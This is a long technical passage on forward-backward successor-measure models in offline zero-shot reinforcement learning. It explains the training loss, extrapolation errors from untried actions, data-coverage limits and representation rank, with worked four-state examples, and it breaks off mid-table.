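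M_s^{π_w→π}(s′) = M_s^{π_w}(s′) + [M_s^{π_w}(w) / M_w^{π_w}(w)] · (M_w^π(s′) − M_w^{π_w}(s′)).

The subscript is the starting state, and the count includes the current state. The fraction is the average discount when the agent first reaches w. The formula replaces the time π_w would have spent after that point with the time π will spend.

Take a corridor with cells 1, 2 and 3. The agent starts in cell 2, goes to cell 3, then walks back to cell 1 and stays. With γ = 0.9:

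- Heading for cell 3 and staying there gives times of (0, 1, 9) from cell 2 and (0, 0, 10) from cell 3, so the fraction is 9/10.
- Heading for cell 1 from cell 3 gives (8.1, 0.9, 1).
- The formula gives (0, 1, 9) + 0.9 × [(8.1, 0.9, 1) − (0, 0, 10)] = (7.29, 1.81, 0.9).

This is correct even though the agent moves right on its first visit to cell 2 and left on its second, which no single π_z can do. The user needs only a subgoal and two policies that the model already covers.

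Stojanovic and Proutiere found the subtracted term hard to estimate with learned measures and dropped it when training the policy that chooses subgoals. In the corridor, dropping the term would leave (7.29, 1.81, 9.9), a total of 19 instead of 10. The simplified formula can still help rank subgoals, but it no longer predicts visits. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, choosing subgoals this way raised the success rate of their own model from 37% to 66%. It made no difference for a standard FB model in the same maze (21% and 20%), which they attribute mainly to FB's weaker control of the robot.

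### One vector for the policy and the task

| Index | Policies within reach | Supplied in advance | Policy for a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB task vector | optimal for an encodable reward | rank d | immediate |
| Feature weights | optimal for a weighted sum of features | the features | immediate |
| Goal state | reach one state | nothing further | immediate, for goals only |
| Proto successor weights | any, with enough basis functions | a collection of coded policies | search |
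| Soft FB vector | optimal with an entropy bonus | rank d, entropy bonus | immediate; search for other objectives |
| Subgoal and two policies | follow one policy, then another | successor measures of both | choose subgoals |

Carvalho and colleagues note that it is common to use a task's encoding as the encoding of its policy. This is done to make policy extraction fast. Di Ventura and colleagues call extraction instant if the computation it needs does not grow with the number of policies in the model. FB meets this standard because the task vector already identifies the policy, but the search in proto successor measures does not meet it. Zheng and colleagues instead remove z from F, so that F models only the behaviour policy.

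Because the same vector represents both the reward and the policy, a user can specify a policy only by stating a reward it maximises. An error in that vector misstates the reward and also selects the wrong policy. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) therefore adds a search through the family for a policy better than the one z_r selects. Such a search can compare policies by F(s,a,z)ᵀz_r, with z varying and the reward fixed, but it may pick a policy only because the model overestimates its value.

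## How the representation is learned from recorded transitions

Training starts with randomly initialised networks. Each update compares the model's predictions with its own predictions one step later, as in the Bellman equation, and adjusts F and B to reduce the difference. The version below is Touati and colleagues' revision of Touati and Ollivier's original procedure.

### From the Bellman equation to a loss

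Take the Bellman equation for π_z, replace the successor measure with F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s⁺)ρ(s⁺), and divide by ρ(s⁺). This gives one condition for each target state s⁺:

F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s⁺) = P(s⁺|s,a)/ρ(s⁺) + γ E_{s′}[F(s′,π_z(s′),z)ᵀB(s⁺)].

The loss is the average squared difference between the two sides, with (s,a) and s⁺ drawn independently from the data. Training adjusts F and B on the left and treats F̄ and B̄, the slightly older copies on the right, as constants.

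The learner knows neither P nor ρ, but it can avoid both by expanding the square. Write x for the prediction on the left, p for P/ρ, and y for the discounted prediction at the next step. Then

(x − p − y)² = (x − y)² − 2xp + terms without x.

The terms without x don't affect training, so the learner can drop them. In the average of xp over s⁺, each state has weight ρ(s⁺), which cancels the ρ(s⁺) in the denominator of p. What remains is the average of x over the states that actually follow (s,a), and the recorded next state s′ is a sample of these. The result is the FB loss:

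L(F,B) = E[(F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s⁺) − γF̄(s′,π_z(s′),z)ᵀB̄(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′)].

In a random environment, the formula uses one sampled next state s′, while the Bellman equation averages over all possible next states. Sampling adds the variance of the target to the loss, but this variance doesn't depend on F or B because F̄ and B̄ are constants, so the best F and B stay the same.

The four-state example shows how the two terms work together. Every recorded "right" at M leads to R, and ρ(R) = 0.08. Let g be the prediction F(M,right,z)ᵀB(R). Suppose that all predictions start at zero, and that the learner can set each one separately and minimises the loss fully in each round. In the first round, the part of the loss that contains g is

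0.08g² − 2g,

which is smallest at g = 12.5. Multiplied by ρ(R), this is 1 unit of time, the visit on the very next step. In the second round, the older copy also predicts 12.5 for an agent that is already in R, so the expression becomes 0.08(g − 0.9 × 12.5)² − 2g. The minimum moves to 23.75, or 1.9 units. The next rounds give 2.71 and 3.44 units, and the sequence approaches the correct 10. The prediction for L stays at zero, because "right" never leads there and no subtracted term raises it.

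The minimum in the first round is −12.5, not 0, because the loss omits the constant terms. Its value therefore does not measure how accurate the predictions are. As Touati and Ollivier note, this kind of training seeks a fixed point, but the loss itself is not observable.

### The three samples

The learner draws a transition (s,a,s′), a target state s⁺ and a task vector z. The transition records where an action led, so it can help train every policy in the family. The target state has to be independent of the transition, since the loss compares how often s⁺ follows (s,a) with how often it occurs in general. The task vector selects the policy. Touati and Ollivier point out that the learner can draw any number of task vectors without using up data.

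In practice, the learner takes its target states from the other transitions in the same batch, so a batch of 1,024 transitions gives about a million transition-target pairs. Blier and colleagues show that the product form FᵀB removes the need for separate target states. The average of (FᵀB(s⁺))² over s⁺ is FᵀE_ρ[BBᵀ]F, so the learner can use the matrix E_ρ[BBᵀ] instead.

The FB loss doesn't require s′ to match an independently drawn s⁺. The cancellation of ρ replaces that match with the term −2F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′), so every transition raises the prediction for the state it reaches. A more obvious method would treat each s⁺ as a goal and give a reward of 1 when s′ = s⁺, but two independently drawn states almost never coincide in a continuous space. Blier and colleagues describe the resulting reward as zero with probability 1 and infinite with probability 0.

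Touati and colleagues also tried the sparse reward in a model designed to reach single goals, and set s⁺ equal to s′ half of the time so that matches would occur. In a maze, this model reached 84% of the score of an algorithm trained on each task's reward, but it reached only 2% on a simulated cheetah. The cheetah tasks do not reward reaching a single goal, so the sparse reward may not be the cause of the low score.

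### A regression on density ratios

Zheng and colleagues derive the same kind of loss from statistics. Least-squares importance fitting estimates the ratio p(x)/q(x) of two probability distributions from samples alone, by minimising

½E_q[g(x)²] − E_p[g(x)].

The minimum is at g = p/q. For FB, g is F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s⁺), p is the successor measure of π_z, and q is the data distribution ρ. Zheng and colleagues use a different counting convention, so they subtract (1−γ)F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s,a) instead of the term with B(s′) in the loss above.

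The direct form of this regression needs samples from the successor measure of π_z, but the recorded trajectories come from the behaviour policy. Zheng and colleagues therefore use the Bellman equation to replace a full trajectory with a single recorded step and the model's own prediction from the next state. This method, called bootstrapping, makes it possible to train on policies that produced none of the data, but it also lets the model's errors enter its own training targets.

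In the norm that Touati and colleagues use, the regression weights the squared error in the predicted time by ρ(s,a)/ρ(s⁺). The starting pair (M,left) makes up 18% of the example's transitions and (M,right) 2%, so the same error counts nine times as much after "left" as after "right". If the model is too small to fit both, it will tend to fit "left". A pair that never occurs has weight zero, so errors there don't count.

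### One training step

With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the learner cannot compare F(s,a,z)ᵀz for every possible action. Touati and colleagues therefore train an additional network, the actor, which takes s and z and returns an action. One step of their procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 transitions and a task vector z for each.
2. Let the actor choose an action at each next state s′, and add a little random noise to it.
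3. Use the older copies of F and B to predict the visits that follow this action.
4. Compute the FB loss and two additional terms, described below, and adjust F and B to reduce the total.
5. Adjust the actor so that its actions have a higher score F(s,a,z)ᵀz.
6. Move the older copies 1% of the way towards the current networks.

Touati and colleagues repeat this a million times. Most of their datasets hold 5 million transitions, and the learner uses each of these transitions about 200 times on average, each time with a new z.

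Half of the task vectors z are random points on the sphere of radius √d. The other half are B(s) for random recorded states s, which represent the task of reaching s. The model is trained only on task vectors sampled this way, and Touati and Ollivier warn that F may be unreliable if the task vector of a new reward falls outside this distribution. Random points on the sphere cover every direction in principle, but in 50 dimensions few of them land near any particular z, so for most rewards the model has to generalise from other task vectors.

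**Target networks.** The older copies F̄ and B̄ change slowly, so the target doesn't jump each time F and B change. Touati and colleagues also train two versions of F and use the smaller of the two predictions in the target, a technique from TD3, an algorithm for learning a single task. In the FB loss, they take the smaller prediction separately for each target state. Predicting fewer visits to a state lowers the policy's estimated value if the state's reward is positive, but raises it if the reward is negative.

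With an actor, the model predicts the visits of the actor's policy, which only approximates choosing the best-scoring action. If there are only a few discrete actions, no actor is necessary. Touati and Ollivier instead give each action a probability that grows with its score, and average the next prediction over all actions.

**The penalty on B.** To keep E_ρ[BBᵀ] close to the identity matrix, the learner adds

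E[(B(s)ᵀB(s⁺))² − ‖B(s)‖² − ‖B(s⁺)‖²],

where s and s⁺ are independent recorded states. The first part makes the vectors of different states more nearly perpendicular, and the rest keeps them from shrinking. Touati and colleagues also fix the length of every B(s) at √d, so in their implementation only the first part has an effect. The fixed length and the identity matrix are not always compatible. In the example, an exactly normalised B has length 1.2 for L and 3.5 for R, because R is rare.

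**The auxiliary loss.** The FB loss trains F to predict the values of π_z for all rewards, but the policy itself depends only on F(s,a,z)ᵀz. Touati and colleagues therefore add a second loss for this number:

L′(F) = E[(F(s,a,z)ᵀz − B(s′)ᵀ(E_ρ[BBᵀ])⁻¹z − γF̄(s′,π_z(s′),z)ᵀz)²].

L′ is the usual squared Bellman error of a Q-function. Its reward, B(s′)ᵀ(E_ρ[BBᵀ])⁻¹z, is the weighted sum of B's coordinates that has z as its task vector. In the original coordinates of the example, this reward is the entry of z for the state s′. If the FB loss is at its minimum for every z, no Bellman error remains, and F̄ and B̄ equal F and B, then L′ is also zero. With imperfect networks, L′ makes training focus more on the predictions that determine the policy. Touati and colleagues give L′ a weight of 1/d and report only modest differences.

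The procedure has changed little since. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023), Jeen, Bewley and Cullen used it with 512 transitions per step, and training took about four hours per environment on one graphics processor. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same setup. Touati and colleagues found training unstable when they fed s, a and z directly into F without first processing (s,a) and (s,z) in separate networks. They also found that, for all the methods they compared, the state features were easy to learn but the predictions and policies were hard. There is no proof that the repeated updates converge.

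### Where the data runs out

| Quantity in the loss | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| s, a and s′ | a recorded transition |
| s⁺ | another recorded transition |
| z | a random draw, or B of a recorded state |
| next action π_z(s′) | the model |

The data supplies every action in the loss except the next action. For that, the learner uses the action the model currently scores highest at s′, which the agent that produced the data may never have tried there. Jeen and colleagues point out that nothing restricts this choice to recorded actions. The learner can therefore train F and B towards targets that the data does not support, and Jeen and colleagues measured the resulting overestimation of values.

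Suppose the agent in the example has a third action at M, "jump", which leads to L but never occurs in the data. For z = (0, 0.5, 1), the model correctly gives "left" a value of 5 and "right" a value of 10. It has to extrapolate for "jump", and it happens to output F(M,jump,z) = (0, 0, 14), which has a value of 14, so the policy chooses "jump". The next update for (S,go) then predicts that the agent will spend 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 units of time in R and none in L, when it will actually spend none in R and 9 in L.

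The model fits the recorded transition from S to M perfectly, but its prediction for (S,go) is still wrong. The predicted 14 units are impossible, since the total can't exceed 10. But no term in the loss compares the prediction for "jump" with what happens after jumping, because the data contains no transition that starts with that action. More training on the same data may change the estimate for "jump" through generalisation from other actions, but it can't check that estimate against an observed outcome.

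In Touati and Ollivier's original procedure, the agent also collects new data with the policies it is learning. An agent that overestimated "jump" would soon try it, arrive in L and record the result. Offline training can't correct the error this way because it collects no new data.

### How errors accumulate

In the example, the model overestimates the value of "jump" by 9, since the action is worth 5. It therefore overestimates the value of (S,go) by 8.1, predicting 12.6 when the agent will get 4.5. In general, if the prediction for the next pair is wrong by δ, a learner that fits its target exactly will be wrong by γδ at the pair before it, and after n steps back the error is γⁿδ. At γ = 0.98, the value Touati and colleagues use in most environments, an error takes about 34 steps to shrink by half, so it can affect predictions far from where the data is missing.

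Errors add up if the model makes a new one at every step. Suppose each update adds an error of δ, always in the same direction. The total error e then satisfies e = δ + γe, so

e = δ/(1−γ).

This is 50δ at γ = 0.98 and 100δ at γ = 0.99, the value Touati and colleagues use for their maze. For example, at γ = 0.98, an error of 0.1 units per step becomes 5 units, a tenth of the total discounted time of 50.

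This is the worst case, because errors with opposite signs partly cancel. If the new errors along a path are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of δ, the total has a standard deviation of δ/√(1−γ²), or only about 5δ. How much errors accumulate therefore depends largely on whether they tend to have the same sign.

### How maximisation selects errors

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to select one whose value is overestimated. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The policy takes the action with the largest error, which averages about 1.5 standard deviations. With a hundred actions, it would average 2.5. A continuous action space has infinitely many actions, but the effect is smaller than that suggests because similar actions tend to have similar errors.

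A single untried action is enough to bias the target. Suppose the model's values for all recorded actions are exact, and one untried action is truly as good as the best of them. If the error in the untried action's value is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the policy picks that action whenever the error is positive, which happens half the time. When the error is negative, the policy picks a recorded action instead, and the error doesn't affect the target. Averaged over both cases, the target is too high by about 0.4σ.

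Combined with bootstrapping, the bias can become very large. If the policy faces ten equally good actions at every step, each with a new independent error of standard deviation σ, the average overestimate e satisfies

e = γ(e + 1.54σ).

At γ = 0.98, e is about 75σ. Real errors aren't fully independent and vary in size, and the bias is much smaller where one action is clearly better than the rest. Even so, errors that average zero across all actions can produce a large overestimate.

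In an FB model, the selection depends on z. The policy chose "jump" because the model wrongly predicted 14 units in R, which has the highest reward. If the model had predicted 14 units in L instead, the value would have been 7, the policy would have turned right, and the prediction for (S,go) would have been correct. Maximisation favours actions for which the model predicts too much time in states that z rewards, or too little in states that z penalises. If a user scores the same policy on an unrelated reward, the predicted visits are still wrong, but the score is as likely to be too low as too high.

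Taking the smaller of the values from the two versions of F reduces this bias. If their errors are independent and the policy picks the action with the highest such value, the average overestimate for ten equally good actions falls from 1.5 standard deviations to about 0.7. But both versions learn from the same transitions and share B, so they may extrapolate in the same way for an action that the data does not contain. Taking the smaller value then changes little.

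## What a dataset determines about a policy that did not produce it

An FB model returns a prediction for every policy in its family, whether or not the data supports that prediction. The amount of support varies by policy.

### Four kinds of coverage

The FB loss combines a starting state-action pair, the policy's next action, a target state and a task vector, and training can fail to cover some values of any of the four.

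| Missing from training | In the four-state example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| starting pair (s,a) | a user asks about (M,right), which the agent never tried | F extrapolates to the pair |
| next action π_z(s′) | a user asks about (S,go), and π_z turns right at M | the training target for a recorded pair contains an extrapolated prediction |
| target state s⁺ | no recorded transition ends in R | the model cannot assign any time to R |
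| task vector z | the reward's z_r lies far from every z drawn in training | F extrapolates in z, even if the transitions are complete |

Whether a dataset covers the next actions depends on the policy, since the same records can contain every action that one π_z takes and none that another takes. The dataset must also cover later actions, because the target for (s′,π_z(s′)) contains a prediction for the pair after it. A dataset therefore supports the prediction for (s,a) only if it contains every pair that π_z visits afterwards, or at least those it visits often enough to affect the prediction.

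Task vectors are the only item in the table that the learner can supply without new records. Touati and Ollivier suggest that a user who knows roughly which rewards to expect could draw z from the corresponding distribution during training. For a z_r that still falls outside the training range, they propose a workaround based on the identity

Q*(s,a) = max over z of F(s,a,z)ᵀz_r.

For an exact representation, F(s,a,z)ᵀz_r is the value of π_z under the reward r. No policy has a higher value than π_{z_r}, so F(s,a,z)ᵀz_r reaches its maximum at z = z_r. Instead of using F(s,a,z_r), the agent can take the maximum over a finite set of vectors z close to the training range. Suppose training covered only z = (0,1,0) and z = (0,0,1), and the new reward is −1 at M, 0.5 at L and 1 at R. The policy that turns left gives (S,go) a value of 3.5 and the policy that turns right gives it 8, so the maximum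 is the correct value. If the set contained only (0,1,0), the answer would be 3.5, which is too low. With an imperfect F, the maximum also tends to select policies whose values are overestimated. Touati and Ollivier did not need this method in their experiments. It does not compensate for missing transitions, since each F(s,a,z) in the set was trained on the same records.

### The support condition

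Touati and Ollivier's support condition requires ρ to be positive everywhere the policies can go, and what this demands of the data depends on B's inputs. In the original version B takes state-action pairs, so ρ must cover pairs. If the agent never turned right at M, ρ is zero for that pair, and the condition fails for any policy that turns right there. In the later version B takes only states, so the condition can hold even if no record shows where "right" leads, provided R appears in the data for another reason, such as some episodes starting there. Touati and Ollivier's extension to partial descriptions of the state weakens the condition further. When B takes only Ms. Pac-Man's position, ρ has to cover every reachable position but not every reachable screen.

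An exact FB representation can therefore exist while the data is insufficient to find it.

### Two environments that produce the same data

Suppose the recorded agent always turns left at M, and some episodes start in R. The records show that "go" leads from S to M, that "left" leads from M to L, and that an agent in L or R stays there. They cover M, L and R as target states, and only "right" at M is missing. The records therefore fit two otherwise identical environments, one where "right" leads to R and one where it leads to L.

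1. The two environments differ only at a pair that the behaviour policy never produces. Every possible dataset, of any size, therefore has the same probability in both.
2. A learning rule turns a dataset into predictions, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Given the same dataset, it produces the same predictions in both environments, or the same distribution of predictions.
3. From (S,go), the policy that always turns right spends 9 units of time in R in one environment, and 9 units in L in the other.
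4. If the rule predicts x units in R, its error is |9 − x| in one environment and |x| in the other. The two errors add up to at least 9, so one of them is at least 4.5.

Econometricians call this a failure of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines identification as whether the data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives. Here the data cannot, and recording more episodes with the same behaviour policy would not help.

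The argument applies to any learning rule, so a larger network or a better optimiser does not help. The first premise fails if the learner has information beyond the transitions, such as a map, or may assume that "right" works as it does at some other junction. The second fails if the learner can try the action. Each of the two environments has its own exact FB representation, and both representations satisfy the Bellman equation at every recorded pair, so the FB loss does not favour the correct one.

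The data still narrows down the answer. It fully determines the answer for the policy that always turns left. For the policy that always turns right, it determines the single unit of time in M. If "right" leads to R with probability p and to L otherwise, the time in R is 9p, so the data allows any value from 0 to 9. For a policy that turns right only 10% of the time, the range is 0 to 0.9. The user doesn't need to know where "right" leads if L and R are the only possible destinations and are equally rewarding, because the value of (S,go) is then the same in both environments.

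### Rare actions and the concentrability coefficient

When an action is rare in the data instead of absent, enough data eventually shows what the action leads to. The amount needed depends on how much the policy's visits differ from the data. The usual measure of this difference is the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between the probability that a policy visits the pair and the probability that the pair occurs in the data. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) traces the coefficient to work by Munos in 2003.

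In the discounted case, the policy's visits must be counted from the current state-action pair and must sum to 1. The table uses the earlier dataset, in which episodes last five steps and the agent turns left 90% of the time. The policies start in S, and γ = 0.9.

| Pair | Share of data | Always left: share of visits | Ratio | Always right: share of visits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (S,go) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
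| (M,left) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (M,right) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| staying in L | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| staying in R | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 13.5 |

The coefficient is 1.5 for the policy that always turns left and 13.5 for the one that always turns right. If the data lacked (M,right), the second coefficient would be infinite. A guarantee for the whole policy family has to use the largest coefficient in the family, so one poorly covered policy is enough to weaken the guarantee.

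The coefficient can grow quickly with the number of unusual choices. Suppose a policy must make three choices in a row, the behaviour policy makes each of them 10% of the time, and any other choice permanently leads elsewhere. Then only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the recorded trajectories reach the end, or 5 out of 5,000. At the final state, the ratio is 1,000 times its value for the behaviour policy. With ten such choices, one trajectory in ten billion would reach the end.

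This growth occurs only if wrong choices lead permanently off the path. If both options at each junction lead to the next one, every trajectory reaches the third junction, and 10% of them contain the right choice there. The ratio then rises by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. Bootstrapping benefits when paths rejoin like this because it can combine a first step from one trajectory with a second step from another. Importance sampling cannot combine steps this way because it reweights whole recorded trajectories by how much more likely they are under the new policy. Wang and colleagues note that its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps when the new policy differs substantially from the one that produced the data.

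The amount of data needed depends on the method. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, 2025) prove error bounds for rules that pick one of several candidate models, assuming that a correct one is among them. For one rule, the bound is proportional to the concentrability coefficient divided by √n, where n is the number of transitions, so a coefficient ten times as large requires a hundred times as much data for the same bound. The bound for another rule has the policy's average ratio under the square root instead of the largest ratio outside it, so an average ten times as large requires only ten times as much data. In the example, the average ratio for always turning right is 11.4.

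*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys PAC bounds and finds that in most of them, the amount of data required is roughly the product of a coverage factor, a problem-complexity factor, and terms for the horizon and the desired accuracy. A simple environment therefore does not compensate for a very large coverage factor. Steier adds that when the coverage factor is infinite, reliably improving on the existing policy is impossible without further assumptions.

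### What linear features can and cannot add

The concentrability coefficient treats each pair separately, whereas an FB network shares parameters between pairs and may learn about one from another. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, accordingly call a bound on this ratio the "most naïve" definition of coverage. When the Q-function is a weighted sum of known features φ(s,a), a more refined measure is

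C = (φ^π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ^π,

where φ^π is the average feature vector along the policy's path and Σ = E_ρ[φφᵀ] describes the spread of features in the data. The measure is finite as long as the policy's average features are a combination of features in the data, even if the data lacks some of the pairs themselves.

With a separate feature for each pair, C for always turning right is 11.4, the same as the average ratio above. If "left" and "right" at M share one feature, and L and R share another, C falls to 1.2, and it would be 1.2 even if the agent had never turned right. But every function built from these shared features gives the two turns equal value, so the apparent improvement in coverage comes entirely from assuming in advance how the turns compare.

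Wang and colleagues prove that estimating a policy's value can take exponentially many samples even when the features are correct and the data covers them well. They assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features, and that the data spreads as evenly over these features as possible. In some environments with H steps, any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With 20 features and 10 steps, this is about ten billion samples.

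Their construction has d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. One action leads from every ordinary state to the next special state, and the other leads to the ordinary state in the same position one step later. The data contains both actions in all the ordinary states but never the special ones, and the policy starts in a special state. The special state's feature vector is the sum of d/2 ordinary feature vectors, divided by √(d/2), so its value can be computed from the ordinary states, but the computation magnifies errors. All the ordinary states lead to the same special state at the next step, so any error in that state's value carries over equally to all of theirs. The sum then multiplies this shared error by √(d/2). For d = 8, the error doubles at each step and grows about a thousandfold in ten steps. Discounting with γ = 0.98 would barely slow this growth.

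In this version, the difficulty is estimating a small average reward at the last step. Wang and colleagues also construct a case with known, sparse rewards and random transitions, where errors in the transition probabilities grow in the same way. This second case is relevant to successor measures because an FB user supplies the reward. Both results prove that such worst-case environments exist, but not that a typical robot or maze resembles them.

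With discounting and no final step, even infinite data may not determine a policy's value. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) shows this with two states and one feature. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads back to itself with an unknown reward r. The data contains only the step from A to B. With features γ for A and 1 for B, the value function is exactly linear, and the single feature is well represented in the data. Yet for γ = 0.9 and r between 0 and 1, the value of A could be anything from 0 to 9. The four-state example has the same structure, with an unknown transition in place of the unknown reward. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the result to a range of feature conditions. It proves that the number of samples required is at least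 exponential and can be infinite, depending on how evenly the data covers the features.

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose a coverage measure that detects this failure. It relies on the matrix

A = E_ρ[φ(s,a)(φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a′))ᵀ],

where the policy being evaluated chooses a′. A standard method, LSTDQ, finds the weights of the Q-function by solving a linear equation with this matrix. In the two-state example, A is γ(γ − γ × 1) = 0, so the equation has no unique solution. The data says only that the value of state A is γ times the value of state B, and every choice of weight satisfies this. The new measure contains the inverse of A and has no finite value here, whereas the spread of features alone looked satisfactory.

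Two stronger conditions make evaluation feasible. Wang and colleagues give one based on how closely the state-action pairs that the policy would visit next resemble the data. If the features of those pairs are spread at most C_h times as widely as the data's at step h, the bound on the squared error grows with the product of all the C_h. Over ten steps, that product is 2.6 if every C_h is 1.1, but 1,024 if every C_h is 2. The other condition, policy completeness, requires that applying the Bellman equation to any linear function gives another linear function. Together with good feature coverage, it reduces the amount of data required from exponential to polynomial.

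A finite concentrability coefficient also does not settle by itself what a dataset determines about a policy that did not produce it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that feature coverage is strictly weaker than bounded concentrability, and proves a lower bound that holds even when concentrability is bounded and the model class contains the true value function.

### Generalising across similar actions

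A natural reply is that neural networks rarely face two unrelated actions called "left" and "right". A robot's torques vary continuously, and if the data contains a torque of 0.50, a network can probably predict the effect of 0.51. This is often reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about the environment as well as the network. Similar actions must have similar long-run consequences. For a policy π and any region X that the user cares about, this means

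|M^π(s,a,X) − M^π(s,a′,X)| ≤ L · distance(a,a′)

for some known constant L. Functions with this property are called Lipschitz.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) apply such an assumption to one-step decisions in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They assume that an action's average outcome varies smoothly with the characteristics of the case, such as a patient's measurements, rather than with the action. Where the behaviour policy never took the action, they report an upper and a lower bound instead of a single estimate. In two partly simulated applications, the bounds were valid and tighter than bounds based only on the assumption that outcomes fall within a limited range.

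The same reasoning applies to actions. Suppose an agent at M chooses a steering angle, the data contains angles up to 10°, and at 10° the agent spends 6 units of time in R. If that time changes by at most L = 0.2 units per degree, an agent that steers at 20° spends between 4 and 8 units there. At 60°, the range is 0 to 10, which includes every possible value. These ranges depend on L, which the data cannot establish for angles it does not contain. Khan and colleagues recommend varying L to see how the conclusions change. An FB model instead returns a single number at 60°, with no indication of how far it extrapolated.

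The assumption can fail even if each single step is smooth. Suppose a wall separates the routes to L and R, and an agent that steers slightly to one side of the wall's edge ends up in L, while one that steers slightly to the other side ends up in R. After one step the two agents are almost in the same place, but their long-run visits are completely different. No finite Lipschitz constant works at the angle where the outcome switches, and a network that interpolates smoothly across that angle will predict a mixture of L and R that no single angle produces.

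Small differences can also grow gradually. Suppose two actions lead to states a distance Δ apart, and each further step under the policy multiplies the distance by at most K. For a reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the two values differ by at most

Δ(1 + γK + (γK)² + …) = Δ/(1 − γK),

provided that γK is below 1. At γ = 0.98, the limit is 50Δ for K = 1 and 98Δ for K = 1.01. For K = 1.03, γK exceeds 1 and the argument gives no limit. A robot that is losing its balance may well be in this situation. The policy can add jumps of its own, because π_z picks the highest-scoring action and may choose very different actions in two nearly identical states.

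Generalisation is therefore most credible for small changes of action where the policy's later behaviour keeps nearby states close or brings them closer together. It is least credible near forks, contacts and falls.

### An experiment that varies coverage

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by varying the share of data that came from the policy being evaluated. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 15 candidate simulators with different strengths of gravity, one of which was the true environment. Each selection rule used recorded transitions to pick a simulator. Its error was the difference between the evaluated policy's return in the chosen simulator and its return in the true one.

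A fraction λ of the data came from the target policy. The rest came from a policy that Liu and colleagues deliberately made very different by training another network architecture under stronger gravity. Most of the selection rules became more accurate as λ increased. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment covers only one target policy and does not test FB.

In further tests with data only from such dissimilar policies, no rule did well everywhere. LSTD-Tournament, which had been the most reliable rule with better data, did worse than a random choice in one environment. A simple rule that compares predicted next states with recorded ones worked well when the candidates differed in gravity, but failed badly when they differed in the amount of random noise. Gravity could probably be identified from an unrelated policy's records because it affects every step the robot takes. The destination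 of "right" at M affects only one pair, so it can't be inferred from records of other pairs.

Choosing among 15 simulators is also an easier task than FB training. The list included the correct simulator, and even a poor choice was physically consistent. An FB model has no such list, and where it lacks data it can predict visits that no environment could produce, such as the 14 units of time in the "jump" example.

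## Errors that complete data does not remove

An FB model can make wrong predictions even when the data contains every action in every state, often enough to establish where each one leads. Its d coordinates may be too few to represent the successor measures of all the policies, and any change to F also changes the policies it has to predict.

### How large d has to be

For finite environments, Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact representation over state-action pairs needs d to be at least the number of pairs. They write the successor measure as a matrix with a row for each starting pair and a column for each visited pair. In their convention, which counts from the current pair and totals 1, solving the Bellman equation gives

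M^π = (1−γ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹.

This matrix is invertible, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) equals the number of pairs. The product of F and B has rank at most d, so it cannot equal the matrix if d is smaller than the number of pairs.

Touati and Ollivier proved the converse, that if ρ is positive everywhere, a d equal to the number of state-action pairs is enough for an exact representation. Together with the result of Zheng and colleagues, this gives the exact threshold for d. Touati and Ollivier assumed an exact representation only in their optimality theorem and proved separately that one exists, although Zheng and colleagues present their own result as a check on something earlier work had assumed.

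The threshold depends on whether the model counts visits to state-action pairs or to states. The four-state example has five pairs, including one each for staying in L and staying in R, so a representation over pairs needs d = 5. The earlier representation needed only three coordinates because it counts states, starting with the next one. Touati and colleagues write this version as M^π = P(I − γP_π)⁻¹, where P has a row for each pair and a column for each next state, and P_π now gives transitions between states. M^π has the same rank as P, which is 3 here because every pair leads to M, L or R. In general, the rank cannot exceed the number of states.

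A model of a robot with continuous joint angles cannot meet even the lower threshold. Touati and colleagues note that an exact solution in a continuous space requires an infinite d, and that a model with finite d produces exactly optimal policies only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. A larger network with the same d doesn't help. Zheng and colleagues set d to 50 or 128 in their control benchmarks.

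### Rewards that a smaller model loses

If d is below the threshold, at least one nonzero reward has a task vector of zero, so the model predicts a Q-value of 0 for every state-action pair. The true Q-values can't all be 0, because the matrix that maps rewards to Q-values is invertible. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the error can be arbitrarily large, since it scales with the reward, but relative to the true values it is always 100%.

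The reward of −1 at L and 9 at R, in the earlier model where L and R share a vector, is a case of this kind. Touati and Ollivier had described such losses in 2021, and they also bound them. Let r_B be the weighted sum of B's coordinates that comes closest to the reward r, with squared differences averaged over ρ. If B is fixed and F is trained perfectly, π_{z_r} is optimal for r_B, and the value it loses on r is at most

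2/(1−γ) × the largest difference between r and r_B.

In the model with the shared vector, r_B must have the same value at L and R:

| Reward at L, R | r_B at both | Largest difference | Bound on the loss | Loss if the agent turns left at M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
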